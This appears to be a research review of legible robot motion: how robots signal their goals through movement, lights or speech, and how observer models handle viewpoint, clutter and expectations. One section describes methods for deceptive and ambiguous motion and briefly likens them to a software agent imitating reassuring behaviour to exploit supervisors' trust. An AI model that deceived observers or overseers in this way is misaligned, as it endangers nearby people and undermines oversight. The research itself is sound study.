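A robot that can display "turning left" may not need to lean left. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared ways of announcing the same action on one robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. They filmed it at a crosswalk, turning, passing someone and starting to move. Within each scene, its route stayed the same and only the signals changed. Spot could lean, crouch or gesture with its arm, show lights or text on a display, or speak.

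The 210 participants each watched ten of the 78 clips online. After each clip they chose what the robot would do next from six options, including "other". They also rated their confidence and their trust in the robot from 1 to 7.

| Signal | Correct predictions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 4.7 |
| Body movement | 44% | 4.2 |
| Lights | 58% | not given |
| Speech | 82% | above 5.5 |
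| Text | 88% | above 5.5 |

All the signals improved accuracy significantly. With no signal, people predicted no better than chance, yet they were moderately confident. Body movement tripled their accuracy but left them significantly less confident. Trust did not differ significantly between signals, so being able to predict the robot better did not appear to make people trust it more.

Combining signals that agreed did not make people more accurate than text or speech alone. When signals disagreed, as when the display said "turning right" while the body turned left, people were no less confident than when the robot gave no signal. This is worrying for safety, because people have good reason to be less sure when signals contradict each other.

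The comparison favours words in several ways. The text and speech stated the answer in almost the same terms as the question. The display was enlarged and easy to see in every clip, whereas a real pedestrian may be behind the robot, in a noisy street or unable to read the language. The body movements came from animation principles and earlier research, not from a planner that calculated which movement would best distinguish the possible actions. Because the route never changed within a scene, the study did not test legible motion in Dragan and Srinivasa's sense. It does suggest that gestures added to an ordinary route are a weak substitute for words when people can see or hear the words clearly.

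Different channels may also suit different messages. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) reports online and real-world studies in which a robot used combinations of speech, gestures and lights. When the robot signalled an error with a rich set of signals that included speech, 54% of people recognised the message. Without the speech, only 28% did, and some thought the robot wanted their attention. Unlike an error, a turn has a direction that the robot can indicate with its body, and spatial cues such as pointing helped people interpret what the robot said about which way it would turn.

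A robot can also plan its movements and its explicit signals together. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) describes a planner that predicts how a person will respond both to the robot's path and to a signal from a wearable haptic device. The planner can save the signal for occasions when movement alone would not be enough. In tests with people whose paths crossed the robot's at a right angle, the robot could convey its intent and avoid collisions. The need for a wearable device limits where this would work, since a stranger in a corridor won't be wearing one.

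### When predictable motion should come first

A legible movement helps only if the robot is right about what it is signalling and about the alternatives the observer has in mind. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) argue that as uncertainty grows, a robot's motion should become more predictable, and lights, sounds or other cues should clarify what it will do next. In their example, a robot handing a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient should prioritize smooth, expected motion over finishing quickly when it is unsure how the patient will move.

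This position paper offers reasons instead of experimental results. One is that a single unexplained lunge may matter more to people than many uneventful movements. Another is that a robot that keeps changing its plan can contradict its own signals. If it swings right to show one goal and then left to show another, an observer may learn less than from a plain approach. The shared-autonomy robot similarly leaves more control to the user until it is confident of their goal.

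A robot that can't tell what a person will do has reason to avoid bold signals. But if the person is the one who is unsure, and the robot can see a safe side to take, a straight path leaves the person guessing. With this distinction, the advice can fit the corridor results, where people had the most trouble with the most predictable robot, which drove straight towards its destination. They knew where it was going but not which side it would take.

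To be predictable, the robot also needs to know what people expect. Earlier models assumed that people and robots share a cost function, although people disagreed about how HERB should move. Pagliarani and colleagues propose estimating expectations from movements that people demonstrate, and then adjusting the estimate according to when people step in:

P(trajectory | goal) ∝ P(trajectory in demonstrations | goal) × P(no intervention | trajectory, goal)

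A movement would count as predictable if people often demonstrate something like it and rarely interrupt it. This estimate would depend on who gave the demonstrations, and people may let a surprising movement continue because they are curious or too slow to stop it. The researchers therefore recommend checking the estimate against how surprised people say they are and how well they anticipate the robot's movements.

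They want motion to convey most of the robot's intent, with other cues clarifying whatever remains ambiguous. Cohen and colleagues' figures are some reason to use words sooner, at least where people can see or hear them. But words can't make up for erratic driving, and a pedestrian looking at a phone may never read the display.

When motion can't resolve the ambiguity, Pagliarani and colleagues say the robot should explicitly yield or ask for clarification. Yielding also has to be legible, because a pause may mean that the robot is giving way, replanning or broken. If it stops in the middle of a two-metre corridor, it is also still in the way. Moving to one side before stopping would show the person which gap to use, and a short spoken message could confirm that the robot is waiting.

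## What happens when the robot misjudges its observer?

A robot plans a legible movement for the observer in its model, who always sees exactly where the robot's hand is, expects it to move efficiently, and has only a few objects to consider. Real people may differ in all of these ways. The robot might then exaggerate its movement in a direction they can't see, or in one that makes them think of the wrong object.

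### Where the observer stands

If the robot's hand swings ten centimetres to the right, a person sitting opposite sees the swing clearly. Someone standing on the robot's left hardly notices it, because the hand is moving almost directly away from them. From there, the two bottles also appear nearly one behind the other.

Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016) point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier planners assumed an "omniscient observer" who always knew the robot's exact position. That is rarely true of a wheelchair user with a robotic arm on the chair, or of an operator watching through the robot's own camera.

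Their planner works with the scene as the observer sees it. It converts the trajectory and the candidate goals to the coordinates of a camera at the observer's eyes, then flattens them into a two-dimensional image. The cost function applies to the path in that image:

observer's cost = C(projected trajectory)

The goal probabilities and the legibility score follow from this cost as before. Someone on the robot's left who is looking slightly down at the table sees the right-hand bottle higher in the image because it is further away. The planner therefore exaggerates by lifting the hand instead of swinging it sideways. In the researchers' example, both paths have the same actual cost, but the lifted one would be less legible to an omniscient observer.

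Nikolaidis and colleagues first tested this online with a moving dot, which 196 people saw from a low side view. People paused at three points, named the goal and rated their confidence. The path planned for their viewpoint scored higher, but the difference was barely significant (p = .040). Scores for both paths fell near the end, when the dot came down towards its goal. People had interpreted its rise as movement away from them, and several thought its descent meant it was changing goals.

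The effect was stronger with a simulated seven-jointed arm (p < .001, 278 responses). People named the right goal 44% of the time when the planner allowed for their viewpoint and 20% when it didn't. But if there were two bottles, as in the paper's illustrations, people would have been right half the time by guessing, so the ordinary legible movement would have misled them and the improved one would have been no better than chance. The researchers concede that changing the arm's movement may not be enough for some viewpoints, and suggest using the robot's head and torso as well.

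### When something blocks the view

A box on the table might hide a robot's hand partway through a reach. The observer then knows where the hand disappeared and how long ago, but not where it is now. Nikolaidis and colleagues estimate where the hand could be if it were moving efficiently towards each goal, and use those positions to update the observer's beliefs. The observer can grow more confident while the hand is hidden, because the place where it disappeared already favours one goal.

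The path the hand took behind the box doesn't affect the model's probabilities once the hand reappears, so exaggeration there is wasted. The planner takes a fairly straight route through the hidden stretch, which leaves more of its cost limit for exaggerating where the observer can see.

In a second online test, 94 people watched a dot cross a hidden area with one small window in it. The planner that accounted for the hidden area sent the dot past the window, while the ordinary legible planner swung it wide and missed the window. People scored significantly higher with the first path (p = .010), and the gap was largest at the middle pause. By the last pause, when both dots were back in view, the gap had almost disappeared, as the model predicts. A real arm would give people more information than a dot, because they could estimate a hidden hand's position from the angle of the shoulder.

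A robot can also misjudge what an observer sees because people turn their heads. The planner in *Legibot* counts only the parts of the path within the observer's assumed 120-degree field of view, and penalises the robot for leaving it. In a test, 132 people watched videos of a robot in a simulated restaurant and said which of two customers it was approaching. On a scale from 0 to 1 that favoured early answers, the *Legibot* planner scored between 0.75 and 0.85, and an ordinary planner scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The test didn't separate the effect of staying in view from the effect of avoiding paths that resembled the way to the other customer.

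### Three people waiting for water

When several people watch a robot, planning its motion for one viewpoint neglects the others. *Legibot* cites research suggesting that, in a restaurant, a path tailored to one person helps that person infer the robot's goal but may make the goal less clear to everyone else.

Faria, Silva and colleagues (2017), in *Me and You Together*, studied a case where every observer was also a possible target of the robot's movement. A Baxter robot poured water for three people at a time, in random order. Each person had to cooperate if they thought the robot was coming to them and move their cup slightly away if they thought it wasn't. Thirty-three people took part, in 11 groups.

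The researchers guided the robot's arm to teach it direct and wide movements. In one condition it used only the direct, predictable movements, and in another only the wide, legible ones. In a third, which they called hybrid motion, it chose between the two. It reached directly if other cups closely surrounded the target or stood near it on the side the arm would come from. It also reached directly when only one cup was left or the target was already obvious. If the other cups were all on one side, it swung in from the open side.

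| Motion | Median time to realise "it's for me" | Median time to realise "it's for someone else" | Movements that people misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 2.63 s | 2.66 s | 6 of 33 |
| Legible | 3.00 s | 1.59 s | 1 of 33 |
| Hybrid | 1.70 s | 1.11 s | 0 of 33 |

People understood hybrid motion significantly sooner than predictable or legible motion, whether or not the robot was coming to them. Predictable and legible motion did not differ significantly from each other. The p-values that Faria and colleagues print for this last comparison don't match their test statistics, but the difference is not significant by either. The difference in misread movements was also not significant, and people were divided over which motion was least confusing, with 13 choosing legible, 11 hybrid and 9 predictable.

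Hybrid motion did best when all three people asked for water at once, the only condition the paper reports. The statistics may also make the result look more certain than it is, because the three people in each group watched the same movements and so did not respond independently.

For a cup midway between two others, a planner that maximised the legibility score would also choose a nearly straight path, so the result does not count against optimised legible motion. Faria and colleagues' legible condition lacked this safeguard, but the hybrid rules provided it. *Through the Clutter* describes a later method by Faria, Melo and Paiva that looks for the movement that works best for all the observers together. That movement could still leave a badly placed observer unsure of the robot's goal.

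### Teaching people how the robot moves

A robot can't tell what motion people expect just by locating them with a camera. If it models their expectations with the wrong cost function, its "efficient" path may surprise someone who knows the goal, and its exaggerated motion may not distinguish the goal from the alternatives for someone who doesn't. The motion could then be neither predictable nor legible, although the robot HERB's wide reach was legible despite such a mismatch.

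One remedy is to change the observer's expectations instead of the robot's movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, showed 25 people videos of the robot HERB reaching for a bottle at 13 positions on a table. Before and after this training, the participants imagined how HERB would reach in six situations, then watched three possible movements and picked the one they had expected. They chose HERB's actual movement 62% of the time before training and 77% afterwards (p = .0035).

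The improvement was limited even though the task was narrow and the examples covered the table closely. After training, people were right 84% of the time about situations they had seen in the videos, but they did not improve on two new situations near the edges of the table.

Another 24 people watched a less natural version of HERB, whose cost function made it move its wrist less and its shoulder more. Their accuracy rose from 34% to 48%. When the options included the more natural movement, more people still expected it than the one they had seen in training. People who saw 21 examples did no better than people who saw 13, and those who saw 29 seemed to do worse.

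The workshop paper *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) offers a possible explanation. It applies a theory of classroom learning in which learners need repetition first and then contrast, which means seeing examples alongside counterexamples while other things stay the same. By this account, the people in Dragan and Srinivasa's study mostly got repetition. To learn how HERB reaches around an obstacle, they might also have needed to see examples of motions it would not make.

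Familiarity can also lead people to stand too close to a robot. In a further experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they could while feeling sure that its arm wouldn't hit them. After watching the videos, they stood about 19 centimetres closer, and half of them were then too close to be safe. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it keeps people from trusting the robot too much.

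### Reaching among many objects

Clutter weakens the assumption that the observer is comparing a few goals. In the *Through the Clutter* user study, 40 people watched Baxter robots reach for one of five objects in a row, or one of 20 crowded together. The robot paused along the way so people could guess its target. It used either the paper's potential-field planner or a version of Bodden and colleagues' planner.

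For both planners, people's guesses were significantly further from the target when the scene had 20 objects instead of five (p < .0001). Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because more objects give people more ways to be wrong. The planners did equally well with five objects, but the potential-field planner was significantly better with 20, so a test on a tidy table may not show which planner will work on a crowded one. Neither planner controlled where the hand pointed, although pointing had helped people considerably in Zhao and colleagues' study with 15 cups.

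The same research group then studied how people manage. In *Investigating Non-Verbal Cues in Cluttered Environments*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) seated 44 people in pairs on opposite sides of a table. Each person received the number of an object to pick up, and the two had to reach for their objects without colliding or talking. They did this with 20 objects on the table and again with 40, some on tiered stands.

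When the researchers asked what had made a partner's movements understandable, 72% of participants mentioned timing, 54% direction and 45% speed. Often one person went first while the other waited, and the pair then kept to these roles. People also said that a partner became easier to read with practice. The cues people remembered using may not be the ones that helped most, but they suggest that a planner that considers only the shape of the path leaves out much of what makes motion understandable.

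Several participants couldn't tell which object their partner wanted, but they quickly recognised its group. The first part of the reach ruled out most of the table, its speed suggested how far the hand would go, and on the stands its height indicated the shelf. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues propose measuring legibility in clutter by whether people identify the right group. That would be enough for someone who only needs to keep their hand out of the way, but not for someone fetching the matching ingredients for a particular cup.

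### Learning the observer model from people's guesses

Researchers could correct the observer model separately for viewpoint, expectations and clutter, but they would have to write each correction by hand. *SLOT-V* proposes learning the model from data that researchers already collect when they test a planner. They show people a movement and ask which object the robot is going for. If 70 out of 100 people say the right-hand bottle, the model should learn to give that bottle a probability of 0.7 for that movement.

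A small neural network, V, takes a position r of the hand and one possible goal G, and produces a number for how strongly that position suggests that goal. The model adds these numbers along the path and turns the totals into probabilities:

score(path, G) = sum of V(r, G) over all positions r on the path

P(G | path) = exp(score(path, G)) / [sum of exp(score) over all goals]

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities come close to the shares of people's guesses. The network's input is the hand's position relative to one goal at a time, so it can handle a new arrangement or a different number of objects without retraining. Earlier systems that learned from people often could not do this. *SLOT-V* describes one, by Busch and colleagues, that learned movements directly from observers' guesses. Such systems usually have to be retrained for a new scene because they learn how to move,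 not what observers think.

The experiments in *SLOT-V*, however, took their target probabilities from four hand-written models instead of people's guesses. These models included Dragan and Srinivasa's and the viewpoint version by Nikolaidis and colleagues. The training set consisted of 100,000 simulated movements of a robot arm in 250 scenes. In new scenes, the network reproduced the hand-written models with 87.5% to 100% accuracy, compared with 75% to 88% for T-REX, an existing method that learns from pairs of movements ranked by quality.

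These results show that one network can imitate several hand-written models, including one that depends on the observer's viewpoint. Because the network was trained on those models' output, it would have copied their mistakes, so the results don't show that it predicts people any better than the models do. The network also doesn't use the order of positions along the path, so it can distinguish an early clue from a late one only by the hand's distance from the goal.

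The amount of data needed is a practical obstacle. *SLOT-V* needed about 10,000 different movements to reach 80% accuracy, and T-REX needed ten times as many. *SLOT-V* describes 10,000 as too many for people to label, but suggests that choosing the training movements more carefully might reduce the number. A neural network also makes it hard to prove that a robot is safe, so where safety is a concern, *SLOT-V* proposes keeping a hand-written formula and learning only some of its settings.

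Later work has taken different approaches. *Legibot* avoids labelled data, which it describes as impractical in some settings. The robot's ordinary planner computes a path to every possible goal, and the robot treats these as the paths the observer expects. This works immediately in a new room, but it again assumes that people expect the paths the planner would choose. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues instead plan to build a model from the video recordings of their pairs. That would capture timing and posture as well as the path, though people may not interpret a robot's arm movements as they do a human partner's.

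### Observers who expect to be shown something

The observer models described so far treat every movement as an attempt to reach something efficiently. But people sometimes move to be understood, and observers may know this. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) modelled the difference between performing a task and demonstrating it to a learner.

Someone doing a task takes an efficient path, but someone showing it to a learner anticipates what the learner will infer and chooses a path that leads to the right inference, even if it is less efficient. A legible planner does for its observer what the demonstrator does for the learner. *Showing versus Doing* found in two experiments that people who were teaching changed their behaviour in the ways its model predicted.

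The study also tested standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which infer an agent's objective from its behaviour. These algorithms normally treat a demonstration as someone simply doing the task, yet they learned more from people who were intentionally teaching. This suggests that the exaggeration in legible motion can help an observer who doesn't realise it is deliberate.

An observer who realises that the robot is trying to show its goal can ask how it would have moved to show a different one, as long as both sides want the goal to be understood. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that communicative demonstrations depend on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something, and that this understanding gives each pause, repetition or exaggeration its special significance.

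A robot can also misjudge its observer by moving efficiently in front of someone who expects exaggeration. Suppose there are two bottles and a cup in a row, with the cup on the right, and the robot reaches straight for the cup. A fifth of the way there, its hand is three centimetres to the right of a path straight ahead. The model from earlier in this report gives the cup a probability of 0.46 and the middle bottle 0.36. But an observer who is used to exaggeration would expect the hand to swing perhaps 15 centimetres to the right for the cup and to move almost straight ahead for the middle bottle, so three centimetres looks like an ordinary reach for the middle bottle.

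Efficient motion is predictable only because people usually expect it, so a robot that habitually exaggerates can make exaggeration the expected behaviour. Once someone has learned that the robot swings wide to reach the bottle on the right, the swing is both predictable and legible, and a straight reach for that bottle is neither. The first few centimetres of the familiar swing would then be enough to show the robot's intent, so it wouldn't have to swing wider and wider.

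It is uncertain how far people would learn such a habit. The familiarisation study suggests that they adjust only partly to movement that seems unnatural, but its participants spent less than an hour with videos of a robot whose movements were not meant to signal anything. People who work beside an exaggerating robot for months might learn much more, but they would also have to learn when it exaggerates. If it switches between direct and wide reaches, as the Baxter did when pouring water, a straight start could mean that the robot is reaching for the middle cup or that it has judged a signal unnecessary.

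## Can the same methods hide or misstate a goal?

A robot that can calculate which movements make its goal clear can also calculate which movements obscure it. If a legible planner reverses each adjustment it makes to the path, the resulting path makes the true goal look less likely.

A robot could use the same methods to hide its goal or to suggest a false one. Ambiguous motion makes the candidate goals look equally likely, so the observer can't tell which is the true one. Deceptive motion makes the observer confident in the wrong goal by making it look more likely than the true one. Much of the literature calls both "deceptive", although they have different drawbacks and effects.

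Suppose the robot wants the right-hand bottle in the earlier example. To deceive, it could swing ten centimetres to the left before crossing over. At the widest point, the observer model assigns the right-hand bottle a probability of 0.08. To stay ambiguous, the hand could move straight towards the midpoint between the bottles and turn right ten centimetres before drawing level with them. Each bottle would have a probability of 0.5 until the turn. With a direct reach, the right-hand bottle's probability would have been 0.97 by then. The deceptive path is nearly seven centimetres longer than the direct one, and the ambiguous path is less than one centimetre longer.

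### How people make a robot deceive

In *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa studied how people would deceive through movement and built a model that lets a robot do the same. The longer journal version, *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), reports seven studies.

In the first study, a senior animator and six people with no special training drew deceptive paths for a disc on a screen. When there were two goals, about two thirds of the untrained people's paths exaggerated the movement towards the false one. 14% alternated between suggesting each goal, 7% went to the false goal normally before turning, and about 5% stayed ambiguous.

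The observer model can express the main strategies as different objectives:

Exaggerated: maximise ∫ P(false goal | S→Q(t)) dt

Ambiguous: minimise ∫ |P(true goal | S→Q(t)) − P(false goal | S→Q(t))| dt

In the switching strategy, the planner maximises the probability of each goal in turn, changing goals after every quarter of the movement. The exaggerated strategy is the exact opposite of legible planning when there are only two goals, but with more goals the planner also has to choose which false one to suggest.

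The researchers then showed 313 people part of a movement and asked where the disc was going. The exaggerated path fooled them most often, followed by the ambiguous path and then the switching one, and the differences between all three were significant. Many who saw the ambiguous path were sure the disc was "clearly" heading for one of the goals, although it was moving straight between them. A path designed only to withhold a robot's goal can therefore still mislead people.

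In another test, the planner's exaggerated path did about as well as the animator's, but it revealed the true goal sooner than a path drawn by one of the untrained people. That person's path circled the false goal before moving to the true one. Circling in itself would not improve the planner's score, because the planner's model of the observer ignores the route taken so far.

The method also worked on a physical robot arm, which 120 people judged online. People who were fooled often expected the robot to move efficiently, as the model assumes. Some said that the first movement to the left would have been inefficient if the robot were reaching for the other bottle. When the hand finally turned towards its true goal, a few thought that it was only adjusting its grip.

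### What deception does to trust

Dragan and colleagues also had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab the bottle the robot was reaching for before it got there. The robot moved predictably in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third.

Only seven participants thought that the robot had meant to deceive them. Two of the others attributed the deception to a programmer, and three attributed the motion to the mechanics of the arm, one saying that it had to stretch out first. Participants trusted the robot less after the deceptive round (p < .01) and rated it a better adversary (p < .001). They also found it more engaging, but that difference was not significant after a correction for testing several ratings.

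One participant who thought the deception was deliberate trusted the robot no less, because it had broken no rules. Others said they trusted it less, even though it had played fairly, because they now knew it could trick them. The sample is too small to show how common either reaction is. The excuses people made for the arm are worrying, though, because someone who doesn't realise a robot has deceived them has no reason to be more careful next time.

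### When the robot tries it again

A robot that always suggests the wrong one of two goals reveals the right one to anyone who notices the pattern. Dragan and colleagues describe repeated deception as a game in which the robot either lies or tells the truth with its movement, and the observer either trusts or distrusts it. The observer wins by naming the true goal, and the robot wins otherwise. The robot's best strategy is to lie at random half the time, because the observer then does no better than chance whether they trust the robot or not.

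In a test of this, 51 people each watched a disc make six movements. They guessed its goal at the midpoint of each movement, then saw where it went. One group saw only exaggerated deception and another saw only ambiguous paths. The third group saw a deceptive movement first, then a mix of deceptive and legible ones.

In the first round, lies misled everyone who saw them, while the ambiguous path misled about 40%. By the sixth round, the ambiguous path was significantly more deceptive than the exaggerated one (p < .01), because people had begun to distrust the disc that always lied. Over all six rounds, mixing lies with truth produced the most wrong answers. People in that group were still following the disc's suggestions at the end, apparently because some had proved true.

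The mixture's advantage is probably smaller than it looks. Everyone in the group saw the same sequence of four lies and two truthful movements, so someone who believed every movement would have been wrong 67% of the time. If the disc had lied once and then chosen fairly at random, that person would have been wrong 58% of the time on average. The degrees of freedom in the main test (2 and 295) also suggest that about 300 answers were treated as independent, although they came from 51 people.

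Six rounds are too few to show where such a contest settles. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider an observer that learns from one encounter to the next.

### How late a goal can stay hidden

Every movement that ends in full view eventually reveals its goal. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) ask how close an agent can get to its goal before that happens. In their example, a convoy is taking an important person to one of five places, and an enemy is waiting to learn which one before sending an assassin.

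They call a step deceptive if the true goal is not the observer's single most likely guess, so a tie counts as deceptive. The last deceptive point is the final such step on the path. To locate it, they measure how much of the necessary journey is complete:

Path completion = lowest cost from the start to the goal − lowest cost from here to the goal

This measure rewards a convoy only for getting closer to its destination while the observer is still uncertain. Counting steps or time instead would reward driving in circles.

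Their observer compares goals in the same way as Dragan and Srinivasa's, by how much the present position adds to the cost of the best route to each. The true goal stops being hidden when it has the lowest added cost. Let a be the lowest cost from the start to the true goal, b the lowest cost from the start to a false goal, and c the lowest cost between the two goals. On the best route between the goals, at a distance β from the true one, the added costs are equal when:

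β − a = (c − β) − b

β = (c + a − b) / 2

The agent can't keep its goal hidden once it is closer to that goal than the smallest β among the false goals. The two bottles are equally far from the start and ten centimetres apart, so β is five centimetres. This observer will favour the right-hand bottle once the hand is within five centimetres of it, however the hand moves.

Masters and Sardina then compared an ordinary shortest path with four deceptive ones on 50 problems from video-game maps, each with several possible destinations. In three of the four deceptive strategies, the path heads for a turning point about β from the true goal. The table shows the average length of each kind of path. It also shows how many paths were deceptive halfway to the radius where the true goal must become clear, and just before that radius.

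| Route | Average cost | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive just before the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| To the false goal first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| To the turning point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| To the turning point, leaning towards the false goal | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| To the turning point, avoiding every revealing place | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

The last strategy hid the goal for as long as possible on paths only 15% longer than the shortest ones. Going to the false goal first made paths 74% longer. Finding the last strategy's paths took nearly 7,000 times as long as finding the shortest ones, because the program worked out the observer's beliefs at each place as it searched. It could avoid most of that delay by calculating those beliefs once for the whole map.

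These figures are for a computed observer, not people. A person who saw the convoy drive through the false destination without stopping would know at once that it was going elsewhere, but the computed observer would stay fooled until the turning point. The figures also count ties and near-ties as deceptive, so the enemy might still send the assassin to the right place by luck.

Masters and Sardina acknowledge that their observer is naive and doesn't expect deception, which they think is reasonable for a first encounter. Later planners often make the same assumption. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) extends the method to several agents that replan as they go, but its adversary is still a passive observer who expects them to take the best path.

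### One setting from clear to misleading

Most of these planners are designed to find either the clearest path or the most deceptive one. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* presents Legibility Modulator, a system that takes a number from −1 to 1 and generates a movement at that level of clarity.

The system measures clarity with an "information potential field", which gives every position x in the workspace a value:

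φ(x) = −log P(true goal | x)

The value is 0.11 when the true goal has a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when two goals are equally likely, and 2.30 when the true goal has a probability of 0.1. To calculate the probability, the researchers assume that a robot heading for a goal is most likely to be near it, with the likelihood falling off in a bell curve. This is much simpler than finding the lowest-cost path to every goal, but it omits the correction for how far each goal was from the start, so it always favours the nearest goal.

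For training data, the researchers drew many smooth curves from the start to each goal, chosen to spread their widest points across the workspace. They added up the field's values along each curve, weighting early positions more heavily, and ranked the curves from least to most legible. A curve's rank became its label, from −1 to 1.

Two diffusion models generate the movement in sequence. The first uses the start, the goal, the field and the requested label to turn random noise into a coarse path. The second converts that path into actions, using the robot's recent positions. The researchers trained the two separately, so the first sets how clear the movement should be and the second carries it out.

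The researchers call a label of −1 "maximally ambiguous", but their formula gives that label to the curve that makes the true goal look least likely. With two goals, that curve suggests the false one, so it is deceptive rather than ambiguous. A path that favored neither goal would rank somewhere between that curve and the direct path. They also call 0 the most predictable setting, although it only marks the middle of the ranking. A direct path would rank there only if about half the training curves were less legible than it.

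The researchers tested the system on reaching for one of two blocks, first in a flat simulation and then with a simulated robot arm. At a setting of 1, it matched Legibility Diffuser, an earlier planner designed only for clear motion. For one of the blocks in the arm test, the two scored 3.88 and 3.85 on a measure of distance from the wrong block, while a diffusion planner not designed for legibility scored 3.05. All three reached the block every time. As the researchers raised the setting from −1 to 1, the paths changed smoothly and their measured clarity rose steadily.

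The steady-rise test measured clarity with the same field that had supplied the training labels, so the result shows only that the system follows its setting. The study had no human participants, so it did not test whether an observer would feel less sure of the goal at −0.5 than at 0.

### Clear to one observer and unclear to another

A robot may want one observer to know its goal and another not to. Yammanuru and colleagues built their planner, called DUBIOUS, for this problem. Each observer has a region of the floor that they can see and a motive between −1 and 1, where positive numbers mean friendly and negative ones unfriendly. The planner looks for the path that maximises:

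[sum over friendly observers of motive × legibility] + [sum over unfriendly observers of |motive| × (1 − legibility)]

The method scores each observer only on the part of the path that they can see. Limited visibility lets the robot inform a friendly observer without informing an unfriendly one, because two observers who saw the same movement and reasoned in the same way would reach the same conclusion. The robot can signal its true goal where only the friendly observer is looking. It can head for a decoy where the unfriendly observer is looking, or stay out of that observer's view.

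Visibility matters even with a single friendly observer. In one scene, an ordinary legible path scored 0.333 because it left the observer's view, while a straight path scored 0.440. DUBIOUS kept the robot in view for longer but reached only 0.452, because the route that stayed in view longest also led towards the wrong goals.

The table gives legibility scores for three scenes with one observer of each kind. A higher score means the true goal was clearer.

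| What the observers can see | Path | Friendly observer | Unfriendly observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions partly overlap | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Avoidance | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friendly observer's region lies inside that of a mildly unfriendly one | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Unfriendly observer's region lies inside that of a mildly friendly one | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
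| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

DUBIOUS separated the two observers well when each could see something the other couldn't. When one observer's visible region contained the other's, the path became less clear to both. In the second scene, the chosen path scored worse than the straight path would have, even on the planner's own objective (0.54 versus 0.57).

The score of 0 for avoidance overstates how well it hides the robot's goal. The planner assumes that an observer who never sees the robot gives every goal a probability of zero, but that observer could still guess. They might also learn something from the robot's absence if the direct route to some of the goals would have brought it into view.

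Yammanuru and colleagues evaluated the paths by calculating what the model observers would believe, not by testing them on people. They assumed that the robot knew where each observer was looking and whose side each was on, and that neither would change. They also found that the paths became more extreme the longer the planner ran, which is the problem Dragan and Srinivasa's trust region was meant to prevent.

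### Good uses and bad ones

Hiding a goal is often harmless or helpful. Feints are part of football, squash and rugby, and a robot opponent that never feinted would be dull to play against. Dragan and colleagues mention a rehabilitation robot that tricks patients into using more force than they otherwise would. Yammanuru and colleagues describe a planner that protects privacy by steering a robot on a sensitive errand away from crowds and private offices. A planner that can score deceptive motion can also help a robot that isn't meant to deceive, by checking its ordinary paths for accidental deception.

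A planner that hides a convoy's destination from an assassin would hide the assassin's destination equally well. Deceptive motion can also be dangerous near people who aren't playing a game. Someone who thinks a robot arm is going left may put a hand on the right, where the arm is about to be. When clarity is a single setting, as in Legibility Modulator, whoever controls it can make a helpful robot misleading without changing anything else.

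### When a clear movement is evidence

The possibility of deception changes what an observer can learn from a legible movement. Suppose the hand swings to the right. Bayes' rule says how far this should shift the observer's belief:

odds of right-hand bottle after the swing = odds before × P(swing right | wants right-hand bottle) / P(swing right | wants left-hand bottle)

The swing is evidence for the right-hand bottle only if a robot that wanted the left-hand one would be less likely to make it. Suppose the bottles start out equally likely and the robot always swings one way or the other. If it swings the wrong way one time in five, whichever bottle it wants, then after a swing to the right the fraction is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and the right-hand bottle's probability is 0.80. If it swings the wrong way half the time, the fraction is 1 and the observer learns nothing, however wide the swing. If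 it always swings the wrong way, an observer who knows this can be certain that it wants the bottle it swings away from.

Dragan and Srinivasa's observer model satisfies the condition by assuming that the robot won't waste movement. A deceptive robot will move farther than it needs to, but in this example a bluff that ends at the left-hand bottle is only about 2.4 centimetres longer than an honest swing to the right-hand one.

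The two movements are identical up to the widest point of the swing, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching more carefully. The observer needs another reason to think that a robot with a different goal wouldn't move this way, such as knowing that it has nothing to gain from a bluff. The same is true of a software agent that could imitate whatever behaviour its supervisors find reassuring. A record of honest movements helps only if the robot isn't building trust in order to exploit it. In the six-round study, a few truthful movements were enough to keep people believing the lies.

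## How does legibility extend from movements to sequences of decisions?

A robot that assembles furniture can reveal its goal through the order in which it picks up parts as well as through the path of its hand. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, describe a robot that can build either a chair or a table. Both need legs, so to show that it is building a chair, the robot should start with the seat or the back. Here a plan, which is a sequence of separate actions, takes the place of a trajectory. The observer still asks which goal the behaviour so far would serve efficiently.

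A five-by-five grid can show what changes. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row and moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. The candidate goals are the two top corners, and the agent's actual goal is the left one. The shortest route takes six steps, four up and two left, in any order, so there are 15 shortest routes.

### When clarity costs nothing

If the agent goes up the middle first, its first four steps fit both corners equally well, and an observer can't identify the goal until the fifth. If it steps left first, an observer who expects a shortest route knows immediately that the goal is the left-hand corner, because reaching the right-hand corner would then take eight steps in total instead of six.

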